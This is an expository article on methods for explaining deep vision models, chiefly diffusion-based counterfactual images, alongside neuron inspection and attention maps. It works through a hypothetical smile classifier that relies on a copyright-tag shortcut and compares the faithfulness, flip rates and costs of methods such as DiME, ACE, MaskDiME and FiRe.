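# Counterfactual Images, Neuron Inspection and Attention Maps as Explanations of Deep Vision Models

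## What an explanation of a vision model's decision has to show

Deep vision models are neural networks that take images as input and label them, search them for objects or answer questions about them. Their behaviour depends on millions or billions of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and nobody can tell why a network made a decision by reading those numbers directly. Researchers have developed several ways to explain these networks. Counterfactual images are edited versions of a picture that change the network's answer. Neuron inspection characterises single units inside the network. Attention maps are heat maps that show which parts of a picture a transformer, one kind of network, draws information from. All three produce pictures that people find easy to interpret, but each needs separate testing to establish whether it shows what the network uses.

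### From pixels to class scores

An image classifier takes an image and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, and its answer is the class with the highest score. The image is supplied as a grid of numbers. A colour picture 32 pixels wide and 32 high has a red, a green and a blue value for every pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) divides the usual classifier into a backbone, which computes features from the image, and a head, which turns those features into class scores. During training, an algorithm repeatedly compares the scores with labels that people gave the images and adjusts the classifier's weights to reduce the error. The developer chooses the labels and the architecture but does not choose the features.

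The backbone of a convolutional network is a stack of filters. *Image Classification with CNNs*, a Stanford lecture by Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025), gives the example of a filter with 5 × 5 × 3 weights applied to a 32 × 32 image. Starting at one corner, the network multiplies the filter's 75 weights by the 75 pixel values underneath, then adds up the products and a constant to get one number. It repeats this at every position where the filter fits, which gives a 28 × 28 grid called an activation map. High values mark places where the image matches the filter's pattern. Six filters give six grids, and the filters of the next layer run over all six at once. Between layers, the network applies a simple nonlinear function, often one that sets negative values to zero. Filters in the first layer often come to detect edges at some angle or pairs of opposing colours, while deeper ones tend to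 respond to larger structures such as eyes or letters.

A channel is the output of one filter across all positions. People who inspect convolutional networks usually count one channel as one neuron, because the same weights produce every number in it. In layers without a spatial grid, a neuron is one entry in the activation vector, the list of numbers the layer outputs.

### Vision transformers and vision-language models

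According to Li and colleagues, convolutional networks dominated computer vision from about 2012 to 2020, and transformers have since taken over. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) built the vision transformer in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* by applying a text architecture to images with as few changes as possible. The model first cuts the image into square patches. For example, a 224 × 224 pixel image cut into 16 × 16 pixel patches gives a 14 × 14 grid of 196 patches. A trained linear map turns each patch's pixel values into a vector, the patch token, and the model adds a second learned vector that encodes the patch's position. The model also places a classification token at the front of the sequence. This token belongs to no part of the image and starts out identical for every image.

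These 197 tokens pass through a series of layers, each with an attention block and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. The attention block moves information between tokens using several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head compares the tokens' vectors in pairs to compute, for every token, a set of weights between 0 and 1 over all the tokens, then mixes information from them in those proportions. The MLP block is a small two-layer network that processes each token on its own. After the last layer, the classification head computes the class scores from the final vector of the classification token alone, so anything in the picture that affects the answer has to reach that token through attention. The smallest model that Dosovitskiy and colleagues describe has 12 layers with 12 heads each, vectors of 768 coordinates, and 86 million weights.

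Neither block overwrites a token's vector. Each one adds its output to what was already there:

x ← x + Attention(x), then x ← x + MLP(x)

(The model also rescales the vector before each block, which this description omits.) Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named this running total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, which is about language models. Karayalçin et al. (2026) use the same description for image models in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*. At any depth, the stream equals the original embedding plus the output of every block so far, which makes 24 additions by the end of a 12-layer model. Information can therefore pass a layer that doesn't use it, and it stays in the stream until a later block cancels it.

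Attention makes it harder to interpret a transformer patch by patch. Before the first attention block, a patch token contains only the content of its own patch. Afterwards, it can contain information from anywhere in the image, so the token at a person's mouth may also carry information about the corner of the photo.

A researcher can also inspect neurons in a transformer, such as the 3,072 hidden units in each MLP block of the 12-layer model. The 768 coordinates of the residual stream are less natural units to inspect. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream, along with the matrices that interact with it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so there is no special reason for a single coordinate to correspond to anything.

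A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text. It joins a vision encoder, typically a vision transformer, to a text decoder, a language model that writes the answer one token at a time. In the common design, as described in *Beyond the Vocabulary* (Kitano, Nishida and colleagues, 2026), the encoder computes visual features, another component maps them into the space of the language model's word vectors, and the results enter the input sequence as visual tokens. The same layers then process both image and words. In LLaVA-1.5, one of the models studied in the paper, a 336 × 336 image becomes a 24 × 24 grid of 576 visual tokens. Gemma 3 uses 256 tokens per image. Because the model outputs a sentence, its decision is no longer one score among a fixed few, and an explanation has to specify which word of the answer it concerns.

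### A smile classifier with a shortcut

Suppose a developer trains a classifier to sort portraits into "smiling" and "not smiling". Most of the smiling portraits came from a photo agency that prints a copyright tag in the bottom right corner. The tag appears on 95 of the 100 smiling portraits and 5 of the 100 others. The rule "smiling if there is a tag" therefore sorts 190 of the 200 portraits correctly without using the face, and the classifier has learned something close to this rule.

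The tag is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. This classifier is hypothetical, but Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, trained real ones on smiling faces with an artificial tag. Shortcuts can also occur unintentionally. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, cite a model that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the picture.

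Ordinary testing would miss the problem. Developers usually set aside a random part of their data for the test, so the test photos carry the tag as often as the training photos do, and the classifier scores about 95 per cent. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues demonstrate this in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) with a toy network that had to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement but fell to random guessing when the shapes moved, because it had learned location. Accuracy on images with the original arrangement could not show whether it had learned location or shape. They also describe a pneumonia detector that performed well on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data and surprisingly badly on those from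 elsewhere. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and hospitals differ in how common pneumonia is.

A developer who suspected that a model was using the copyright tag to classify smiles could test it on portraits in which the tag appears equally often with smiling and unsmiling people. The accuracy of a model that relied only on the tag would drop to 50 per cent. But the developer would have to suspect the tag before running this test. Explanation methods are attractive largely because they might prompt that suspicion, and each family of methods is used to answer a different question.

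A counterfactual image shows a developer what change would flip a classifier's answer. For example, software edits a portrait of an unsmiling man as little as possible until the classifier labels it "smiling". If the man still looks glum but a tag has appeared in the corner, the developer has good reason to suspect that the classifier relies on the tag.

In neuron inspection, a developer picks a unit, such as a channel in a late layer, and tries to find out what it responds to. The developer gathers the photos that activate the channel most, or has an optimiser generate an image that does. If these images all contain small lettering at the bottom right, the channel is worth investigating further.

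If the smile classifier is a vision transformer, the developer can use an attention map, which is meant to show where the model reads from. *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps* (2026) describes the basic method, which takes the weights that the classification token gives to the patches and arranges them in the shape of the image. For the 196 patches above, this produces a 14 × 14 heat map, and the developer checks whether it is bright at the mouth or at the corner.

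Attention maps are closely related to an older tool, the saliency map, which is a heat map that scores each pixel or region of an image by its estimated importance for an output. *xAI-CV* (Nguyen, Pham and Vo, 2025) traces the original version to Simonyan and colleagues. That version uses the gradient of the class score, meaning how much the score would change if one pixel changed very slightly.

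### Faithfulness and plausibility

If the developer's software returned a heat map with a bright spot on the mouth, the map would be wrong, because covering the mouth would not change this classifier's answer. It would still look right, since people recognise a smile by the mouth. A correct map would have its bright spot on the corner of the image, which would look like a bug.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue for distinguishing plausibility from faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to a person, and faithfulness is how well it matches what actually drives the model's output. The mouth map is plausible but unfaithful, while the corner map is faithful but implausible. If the classifier had learned to use mouths, a single map could have had both qualities, which is why they are easy to confuse in practice. Jacovi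 and Goldberg were writing about language systems, but the distinction does not depend on text.

They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's reasoning. The stakes are lower in the smile example, but the mechanism is the same, because the mouth map would reassure the developer about a classifier that fails on untagged smiles.

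Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that researchers should not measure faithfulness by asking people whether explanations look good. Anyone who could judge faithfulness would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Comparing heat maps with regions that a person has marked as correct has a similar problem, because it would give the mouth map a high score. Even an improvement in users' performance is weak evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust predictions that came with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, although the highlights have no connection to how the model works.

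*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, gives a usable standard for faithful heat maps, which should mark every region with a substantial influence on the output and leave the rest unmarked. The developer can check a map against this standard by erasing parts of the image. Removing the regions that the map scores highest should change the answer, and removing those it scores lowest should not. The mouth map fails both tests. However, a grey box over the corner creates a photo unlike any in the training data, and the classifier may react to the box itself. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* reports that filling regions with a fixed value can confound the results for this reason, which has led researchers to look for more natural replacements.

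Erasure also assumes that each region affects the decision independently. If a classifier answered "smiling" whenever it detected either a tag or raised cheeks, removing just one of them from a photo with both would not change the answer, so each would wrongly appear irrelevant. Jacovi and Goldberg list this independence among the assumptions behind existing tests, without endorsing it. They also doubt that any explanation can be perfectly faithful, because an explanation simplifies the model and so must be wrong on some inputs. They want researchers to ask instead how faithful a method is, for which models and on which kinds of input. That question seems more useful for the smile classifier too, because a method that exposes the tag in most photos would be worth having even if it failed on some.

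### Single decisions, components and causes

Explanations also differ in scope. A counterfactual image for one portrait concerns one decision. If adding the tag changes the model's answer for this man from "not smiling" to "smiling", a very broad grin might still produce "smiling" without the tag, and only tests on many portraits would show how general the dependence on the tag is. A description of a neuron concerns one component across all inputs. It may be true that a channel responds to copyright tags, but if the classification head gives that channel almost no weight, the description explains no decision. An attention map describes only one attention head, or some combination of heads, on a single image.

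The kind of evidence also matters. Suppose the developer finds a channel that is active on nearly every smiling portrait and names it the smile neuron. In this dataset nearly every smiling portrait also has a tag, so the channel could just as well be a tag detector. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a paper on chess-playing models, separates correlational evidence, in which an internal quantity rises and falls with some property, from causal evidence, in which changing that quantity and nothing else changes the output as predicted. The developer needs to intervene, and can do so with either of two tests. A channel can pass either test and fail the other, because they measure different things. Editing the tag out of the photos while leaving the faces alone shows what the channel responds to, while setting the channel to zero and rerunning the classifier shows whether the answer depends on it.

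The same gap appears with probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a concept from a network's activations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) warns that a probe can succeed using activations that have no causal link to the output. A probe might recover "wears glasses" from the smile classifier's features even if glasses never affect its answer. Attention weights are also observations of the running model, and a high weight on the corner is a reason to intervene there.

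*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that an intervention on one input supports a claim about that input, and that extending the claim to other inputs requires further assumptions about how the model works. *The Weight of Silence* adds that an effect seen under only one type of intervention may be a side effect of that intervention. If covering the tag with a grey box changes the smile classifier's answer, the developer should also try replacing the tag with matching background, and adding the tag to photos without one.

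## How counterfactual images are made

Counterfactual methods search for an edit to a picture that would make a trained classifier give it a different, chosen label. They are given only the picture, the classifier and the desired label, whereas a developer who replaces the copyright tag with matching background is testing an edit that somebody has already thought of.

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed explanations of this form for automated decisions in general. For example, someone refused a loan could learn what income would have led to approval. The article deals with EU data protection law and discusses using such explanations to understand a decision, contest it and change future ones.

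Early methods edited an image by copying in parts of existing photographs. *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal et al., 2019) looks for the regions of a photo that would need to change, and how, for a model to predict a chosen other class. It takes a second photo, which the model assigns to that class, and copies regions from it into the first until the decision changes. This can replace a head with a different part, so *Making Heads or Tails* (Vandenhende, Mahajan et al., 2022) also requires both regions to show the same part of the object. A swap can still only insert what the second photo contains. Most current methods instead create new content with a generative model.

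### The nearest image with a different label

Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, write the search as a minimisation. Given an original picture x, a classifier f and a target label y′, the software looks for the picture x′ with the lowest value of

λ · L(f(x′), y′) + D(x′, x)

L measures how far the classifier's prediction is from the target, D measures how far the image is from the original, and λ sets their relative weight. A good counterfactual must be valid, meaning that the prediction changes to the target, and it must also be close to the original and look realistic. The formula covers validity and closeness but has no term for realism. Researchers usually report validity as a flip rate, the share of attempted counterfactual images that change the model's prediction.

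An example with two numbers shows how much depends on D. Suppose a very simple smile classifier measures only the visibility of the copyright tag, a, and how far the cheeks are raised, b. It computes

f = 2a + b − 4

and answers "smiling" when f is positive. A portrait with a = 3 and b = 1 scores 3. To flip the answer, the portrait has to reach the line 2a + b = 4 and go very slightly past it.

If D is the straight-line distance, the shortest route meets that line at a right angle, at the point (1.8, 0.4), which is 1.34 away. If D is instead the sum of the absolute changes (the L1 distance), the smallest change alters only a, because a unit of a moves the score twice as much as a unit of b. The result is (1.5, 1), a total change of 1.5, compared with 1.8 for (1.8, 0.4). Changing only b would require lowering it to −2, which may not correspond to any possible face.

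The explanations differ even though the classifier and the portrait are the same. Both versions fade the tag, but the straight-line version also lowers the cheeks a little, while the L1 version leaves the face unchanged. Both correctly describe a change that flips the classifier's answer. A developer who saw only the L1 version might wrongly conclude that the classifier ignores cheeks.

The result also depends on λ. If L is the score f and D is the squared straight-line distance, the minimum lies at (3 − λ, 1 − λ/2). With λ = 1, this is (2, 0.5), which still scores 0.5, so the answer doesn't flip. The minimum reaches the boundary at λ = 1.2, and at λ = 2 it overshoots to (1, 0). Nobody can solve for the right value in a deep network, so some methods start with a small λ and raise it if the answer hasn't changed.

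### Why the same search over pixels finds noise

A 128 × 128 colour picture has 49,152 values, compared with two in the example. Suppose that these values run from 0 to 1 and that a linear classifier gives each one a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01. Shifting every value by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the score reduces it by 49,152 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 4.9. No viewer would notice the shift, and its straight-line distance is only 2.2. Painting out a tag that covers 480 of the values, with a change of 0.8 in each, gives a distance of 17.5. The invisible change is therefore a much better solution to the minimisation problem.

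An adversarial example is an image with changes that a person barely notices but that alter the model's answer. Deep networks are highly susceptible to such changes, even though they are not linear. Oueslati and colleagues describe the fast gradient sign method as a simple way to make one. It computes the gradient of the loss L, then changes every pixel value by the same small amount in the direction that lowers the loss. The result is valid and close to the original.

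An adversarial example reveals something true about the classifier, since the classifier's answer changes. But as Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023) point out in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, people see the change as noise and learn nothing they can act on. Visible artefacts cause the same problem as the grey box over the corner of the portrait, because the classifier may be reacting to how unusual the picture looks.

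The search therefore needs to stay on or near the data manifold, the tiny fraction of possible pixel patterns that look like real examples of the data. One option is to train the classifier to resist adversarial attacks, since attacks on such robust classifiers tend to produce meaningful changes. However, robust training usually lowers accuracy, and it produces a different classifier from the one the developer wanted to explain. It is more common to leave the classifier unchanged and restrict the search with a generative model trained on real images. Earlier work used generative adversarial networks, which Oueslati and colleagues describe as often unstable to train, and variational autoencoders, which tend to produce blurry images. Diffusion models have largely replaced both.

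### Guiding a diffusion model with a classifier

A diffusion model is a generative model that makes images by removing noise. During training, an algorithm mixes real images with random noise and adjusts a network to predict the noise. The mixture at step t is

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

where x_0 is the clean image, ε is the noise, and ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t rises. To generate a new image, the model starts from pure noise and works backwards, removing a little at each step.

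Counterfactual methods start partway instead. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, introduced the first of them, DiME, which adds noise up to step 60 of 200. The coarse layout of the face survives this and the model redraws the details. While it does so, the classifier steers each step:

x_{t−1} ~ N(μ − Σ∇L, Σ)

Here μ is the slightly cleaner image that the diffusion model predicts, Σ describes how much randomness it adds, and ∇L is the gradient of a loss that is low when the classifier gives the target label. Each step shifts μ in the direction that lowers the loss, then draws the next image at random around the shifted μ. The shift makes the target label more likely, and repeated denoising tends to keep the image realistic. DiME's loss also includes a perceptual term, which penalises large differences between the features of the new image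 and those of the original.

The classifier learned from clean photos, but x_t is noisy. Other guided diffusion methods train a classifier on noisy images, but here that would explain the wrong model. Jeanneret and colleagues measured the effect of this mismatch by comparing variants of DiME. Applying the classifier directly to the noisy images gave a flip rate of 19.7 per cent, not much above the 8.6 per cent from noising and denoising without guidance. Using the gradient computed on the original photo at every step raised the flip rate to 70.0 per cent. That gradient is free of noise but doesn't account for edits already made.

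DiME reached 97.9 per cent in the same comparison by giving the classifier a clean image each time. At every step, it runs the ordinary diffusion process from the current noisy image to a clean one and computes the loss gradient on the clean image. It rescales the gradient by 1/√ᾱ_t, uses it to take one guided step from the noisy image, and repeats the procedure from the result. If the final image doesn't change the classifier's answer, DiME starts again with a larger weight on the classification loss, moving from 8 to 10 to 15.

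This takes a lot of computation. Denoising from step 60, then from step 59, and so on down to step 1 requires 60 × 61 / 2 = 1,830 runs of the diffusion network, consistent with the roughly 1,800 per explanation that Jeanneret and colleagues report.

FastDiME avoids the inner loop. Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, observed that the diffusion network already predicts the noise at each step, so solving the mixing equation for x_0 gives an immediate estimate of the clean image:

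x̄ = (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε̂) / √ᾱ_t

For example, a pixel value of 0.8, with ᾱ_t = 0.64 and noise of 0.5, becomes 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.94. If the network predicts the noise correctly, the formula returns 0.8. If it predicts 0.4, the formula returns 0.875, an error of 0.075. At a much noisier step, with ᾱ_t = 0.04, the same error in the predicted noise would shift the pixel by 0.49. The one-step estimate is therefore poor early in denoising, when the image is noisiest. It also tends to be blurry because it averages over all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one.

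Weng and colleagues timed both methods on 1,000 portraits from CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces that most of this research uses. DiME took 12 hours and 10 minutes, with a flip rate of 97.2 per cent for smiles, and FastDiME took 46 minutes, with a flip rate of 99.0 per cent. FastDiME's images were slightly less realistic on average. Their Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the overall statistics of two sets of images and is lower when they are more alike, was 4.18, compared with 3.17 for DiME.

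Using a diffusion model does not completely prevent adversarial examples, because the classifier's gradient can still steer the image towards small, meaningless changes. Saifullah, Agne and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *DocVCE*, which explains classifiers of scanned documents. They adopted a filter from earlier work that compares the classifier's gradient, patch by patch, with a second gradient derived from the diffusion model. The filter sets the classifier's gradient to zero in patches where the two point in very different directions.

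*Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) uses an adversarially robust classifier as the reference instead. If the gradient of the classifier under study points more than a set angle away from the robust classifier's gradient, the method projects it back to within that angle. According to *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025), when the two gradients disagree strongly, the counterfactual comes mainly from the robust classifier's gradient. This may make the image look better, but it also makes it less clear which classifier's decision the image explains.

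### Filtering an adversarial attack

Jeanneret and colleagues' later method, ACE (Adversarial Counterfactual Explanations), starts from an adversarial attack. The attack changes the pixels directly, but before each evaluation the software adds a little noise to the picture and removes it with a diffusion model, which takes 5 of 50 diffusion steps in the CelebA experiments. This also removes fine adversarial patterns, so the attack can lower the loss only through changes that survive, such as a different mouth. *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors* (2025) describes the diffusion model in ACE as a filter that keeps the image on the data manifold.

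Filtering also alters details unrelated to the decision, such as the hair. ACE therefore has a second stage, which compares the edited picture with the original, marks the places that changed most, and runs the diffusion model again so that everything outside those places matches the original.

Jeanneret and colleagues ran ACE on real images with both distances from the two-number example. As in that example, the L1 distance gave sparser, more local edits than the straight-line distance (L2). Neither was better in general. For smiles, Weng and colleagues measured flip rates of 97.6 per cent with L1 and 84.3 per cent with L2. For turning sorrel horses into zebras and back, Jeanneret and colleagues measured flip rates of 47 per cent with L1 and 81 per cent with L2. A likely reason is that a smile occupies a small part of a face, while stripes cover most of a zebra.

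In Weng and colleagues' timing test, ACE took 2 hours and 18 minutes, much less than DiME. But it used about eight times as much graphics memory, because the attack must compute gradients through the denoising steps.

### Restricting where the edit can appear

An edit that alters the mouth, hair and background at once is hard to interpret, even if it changes the model's answer. Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and Sadlej (2024), in *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint*, argue that such scattered edits invite confirmation bias, since viewers can pick out the change they expected to matter. Their method allows edits only inside a region fixed beforehand, which the user can draw by hand, so if the answer changes, editing something inside that region was enough to change it.

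FastDiME chooses its region automatically by comparing the current clean estimate with the original and freezing the pixels that have barely changed. It starts only halfway through, when the estimates are no longer too blurry. *MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that masks of this kind still let updates spread over much of the image. Its method computes a new mask at every step from the classifier's gradient. For smiles, it selects the 5 per cent of pixels where the gradient is largest, then widens the selection slightly.

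In Guo and colleagues' comparison of variants, the mask mattered greatly once the method relied on one-step estimates. With DiME's settings, replacing the repeated denoising with a one-step estimate cut the flip rate from 97.2 to 55.2 per cent and raised the FID from 3.17 to 95.76. Making the guidance eight times stronger raised the flip rate to 100 per cent, but the FID was still 15.94 and the pictures had visible artefacts. Adding the gradient-based mask lowered the FID to 0.71 without reducing the flip rate. MaskDiME is more than 30 times faster than DiME and 2.5 times faster than FastDiME.

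Part of that improvement in FID comes from changing less of the image. Jeanneret and colleagues noted that untouched pixels dominate the score when counterfactuals are compared with the originals. A method that edits 5 per cent of a photo will look realistic by this measure almost regardless of what it draws there. They proposed a stricter version that compares counterfactuals made from one half of the dataset with images from the other half. On that version, MaskDiME scored 3.29 and DiME 4.89, a much smaller improvement.

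### FiRe from start to finish

FiRe (Fixed-noise Refinement), which Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *FiRe*, published in August 2026, combines most of these ideas. Suppose the input is the portrait of the unsmiling man, X₀, and the target label is "smiling". FiRe first mixes the portrait with random noise, once:

Z₀ = (1 − t) · X₀ + t · noise, with t = 0.4

All later edits act on this mixture, and the noise level stays the same. In DiME and its successors, the noise level falls at each step, so early edits tend to spread over the whole image and late ones can change little. FiRe's fixed level is a compromise between these extremes. In tests on smiles, t = 0.2 flipped only 87.3 per cent of decisions, while t = 0.8 flipped nearly all but raised the FID from 1.98 to 12.6.

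FiRe then runs for up to 15 rounds. Each round starts with a saliency map of the current clean picture, which in the first round is the original portrait. To make the map, the software takes the gradient of the "smiling" score, ignores the sign, and averages the result over 20 slightly noisy copies of the picture to make it more stable. For smiles, it keeps the top 5 per cent of pixels, or about 819 in a 128 × 128 image. It then keeps only the largest connected patch and widens it by two pixels.

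The method builds two masks from this patch. The hard mask combines the current patch with the patches from all earlier rounds, and it determines where the noisy mixture can change. Including the earlier patches keeps a half-finished edit from disappearing whenever the saliency map moves elsewhere. The soft mask contains only the current patch, with blurred edges, and determines where changes show in the clean picture.

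Next, FiRe computes a loss on the clean picture:

loss = 1.0 · classification + 0.20 · perceptual + 0.01 · total variation

The classification term is low when the classifier answers "smiling". The perceptual term penalises departures from the original portrait, and the total variation term suppresses small local artefacts. FiRe traces the gradient of this loss back to the noisy mixture and applies it only inside the hard mask:

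inside: Z ← Z − η · gradient
outside: Z ← Z₀

The reset outside the mask stops the rest of the picture from drifting. The step size η is not constant. It grows with the number of rounds and shrinks as the classifier's probability for the target, p, approaches 0.85. After a small fixed step in round 0, it is

η = 0.02 · (k / 14) · (0.85 − p) / 0.85

in round k, or zero if p is already above 0.85. Halfway through, at k = 7, a portrait with p = 0.34 gets a step of 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.006. Portraits that are hard to flip therefore get stronger pushes later on, and easy ones are not edited more than necessary.

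A second network then converts the updated mixture into a clean image in a single pass, using a technique called Pixel Mean Flow. Unlike the network in FastDiME, it was trained to predict clean images directly, so its output is sharper than a one-step diffusion estimate. FiRe pastes this prediction into the original portrait through the soft mask and runs the classifier on the result. If p has reached 0.85, the picture is the finished counterfactual; otherwise, another round begins. More than 99 per cent of successful runs finish within 10 rounds.

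With two possible labels, the decision flips at p = 0.5. FiRe edits images past that point by design, so its edits are small but larger than the minimum needed to change the decision.

A more important limit is that the edit can only appear where the last saliency map allows it, because the software copies everything outside the soft mask from the original. FiRe could reveal the smile classifier's dependence on the copyright tag only if the largest salient patch lay in the corner, which is not guaranteed for a photo without a tag. The gradient measures the effect of tiny changes, and a tiny change to an empty corner may have little effect even if a complete tag would flip the classifier's answer. The mask might then cover the mouth, and FiRe would either find an edit there that flips the answer or fail. Keeping only the largest patch adds to the risk when a classifier relies on two separate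 regions. MaskDiME has a similar weakness, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that noisy gradients can misplace its masks on datasets with many classes. Edits are therefore well localized partly because of the method, and separate tests are needed to check whether they are faithful.

The table shows what each part of FiRe contributes to its performance on smiles in CelebA-HQ, a higher-resolution version of CelebA. The last column is the average number of facial attributes that changed, according to a separate network.

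| Version | Flip rate (%) | FID | Attributes changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One guided update | 41.6 | 27.36 | 3.40 |
| 15 updates, falling noise level | 90.3 | 31.49 | 2.98 |
| 15 updates, fixed noise level | 95.2 | 19.13 | 2.95 |
| Fixed level with FiRe's masks | 99.9 | 3.97 | 1.44 |
| Masks and variable step size | 99.9 | 3.47 | 1.42 |
| Full method, with early stopping | 99.9 | 1.98 | 1.22 |

The masks account for most of the drop in FID, as expected, since leaving pixels unchanged lowers the score. The benefit of the fixed noise level is clearer, because masks can't explain the difference between the second and third rows, which both lack them.

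Zeng and colleagues report that FiRe makes 1,000 smile counterfactuals in 6.37 minutes, about three times faster than MaskDiME and with about an eighth of the computation. Both methods flipped the classifier's decision every time in the CelebA test. These figures exclude training. FiRe needs its own image predictor for each dataset, which took 20.4 hours to train on four graphics processors for CelebA, whereas MaskDiME can reuse published diffusion models. Because FiRe saves roughly 13 minutes per 1,000 images, a developer would need to make nearly 100,000 counterfactuals to recover the training time. FiRe therefore suits large audits of a classifier better than a handful of explanations, unless the predictor already exists.

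### Latent flows, text prompts and concepts

Some methods reduce computation by working on a compressed version of the image. An autoencoder turns the image into a much smaller array of numbers, its latent representation, and turns the edited array back into an image. *CLEAR* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) combines this with flow matching, a relative of diffusion in which a network predicts the direction from the current noisy state towards a realistic image. The classifier's gradient often points partly against that direction. CLEAR splits the gradient into a part that opposes the flow and a part that does not, and weakens only the opposing part, more so when the conflict is stronger. In the smile tests, removing the opposing part entirely lowered the flip rate from 99.6 to 95.6 per cent, and keeping all of it raised the FID from 2.18 to 4.47.

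Decoding the compressed image can slightly alter regions outside the intended edit, so CLEAR restores the original pixels outside a mask. The mask comes from Grad-CAM, another saliency method, and restricts the edit as FiRe's does. CLEAR runs 2.5 times faster than MaskDiME and uses published models without further training. Its images score slightly worse than FiRe's on CelebA-HQ smiles, with an FID of 2.18 against 1.98.

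Text-guided methods use image generators that take written prompts. According to Oueslati and colleagues, these methods change the picture by adjusting the numerical representation of the prompt, and do not need the classifier's gradient to steer each step. That could help a developer who can query a classifier but cannot access its weights. The results are less consistent so far. In the figures Guo and colleagues collected, a text-guided method called TiME flipped 97.1 per cent of smile decisions but only 81.8 per cent of decisions about whether a car should drive on or slow down. MaskDiME flipped all of the driving decisions.

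Oueslati and colleagues' own method, C-VCE, lets the user request a change by name. They build a layer into the diffusion network that represents concepts such as "smiling" or "young" as values between 0 and 1. When the user sets "smiling" to 1, the network removes the noise in line with that setting. A gradient-based mask again limits the area of the edit, and a second term pulls everything outside it back towards the original. C-VCE flipped 97.9 per cent of smile decisions, compared with 99.8 per cent for a method that steers a latent diffusion model with the classifier's gradient. C-VCE made smaller edits, and the gradient-steered method sometimes produced glowing teeth.

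The two methods differed far more when Oueslati and colleagues asked for beards on women, which are very rare in CelebA. The gradient-steered method flipped the classifier's answer in 74.8 per cent of cases, often by adding facial hair that looked artificial. C-VCE flipped it in 1.3 per cent and mostly left the faces unchanged, because its diffusion network had learned that the two attributes do not occur together. Oueslati and colleagues present this as respect for the data manifold, but it also means that C-VCE could not show a developer how the classifier treats a bearded woman, because the generator would rarely produce one.

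## What counterfactual images reveal about a classifier, and when they mislead

The best counterfactual methods can now flip nearly all of a classifier's decisions about smiles with small, realistic edits. A flip shows that the classifier labels two similar images differently. Developers usually want to draw a broader conclusion, such as that the classifier relies on a copyright tag, and a realistic image can lead them to the wrong conclusion.

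### Quirks among realistic images

Bender and colleagues argued in June 2025 that keeping the search near the data manifold is not enough, because a classifier's score can also vary erratically from one realistic image to the next. A search for the nearest image with a different label is likely to find one of these erratic changes in score, which may require a smaller edit than any change to the feature the classifier mainly uses.

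Suppose the portrait of the unsmiling man can vary realistically in two ways, the opacity of the tag (a) and the height of the eyebrows (e), both on a scale from 0 to 1. The classifier's score is 4a − 2, so it answers "smiling" once the tag is more than half visible. A quirk left by training also adds 3 to the score when e is between 0.30 and 0.31. The man has no tag and an eyebrow height of 0.28. To flip the answer, a must rise by just over 0.5 or e by 0.02, so the search returns the smaller change, which is to the eyebrows. The edited picture is realistic and does flip the answer, but if the eyebrows rise slightly further, to 0.35, the answer reverts to "not smiling". A developer who saw only this edit would suspect the eyebrows and miss the tag.

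Bender and colleagues address this by smoothing the classifier before searching. In the example, averaging the score over a window 0.2 wide along the eyebrow axis shrinks the quirk from 3 to 3 × 0.01 / 0.2 = 0.15, which is too small to flip the answer. The slope along the tag axis stays at 4.

Averaging over every direction in a real image is infeasible, so the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE) does this indirectly. It trains a second network to imitate the classifier on altered data, including adversarial images and blends of two photos, which gives the imitation smoother gradients. The search then follows the imitation's gradient through a diffusion model, much as ACE follows the classifier's own. SCE restores unrelated parts of the picture after every step, whereas ACE does so only at the end. The search stops once the original classifier's prediction changes. To make another counterfactual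 for the same picture, SCE locks the changes it has already used, so the search must alter the picture in a different way.

### Measures beyond the flip rate

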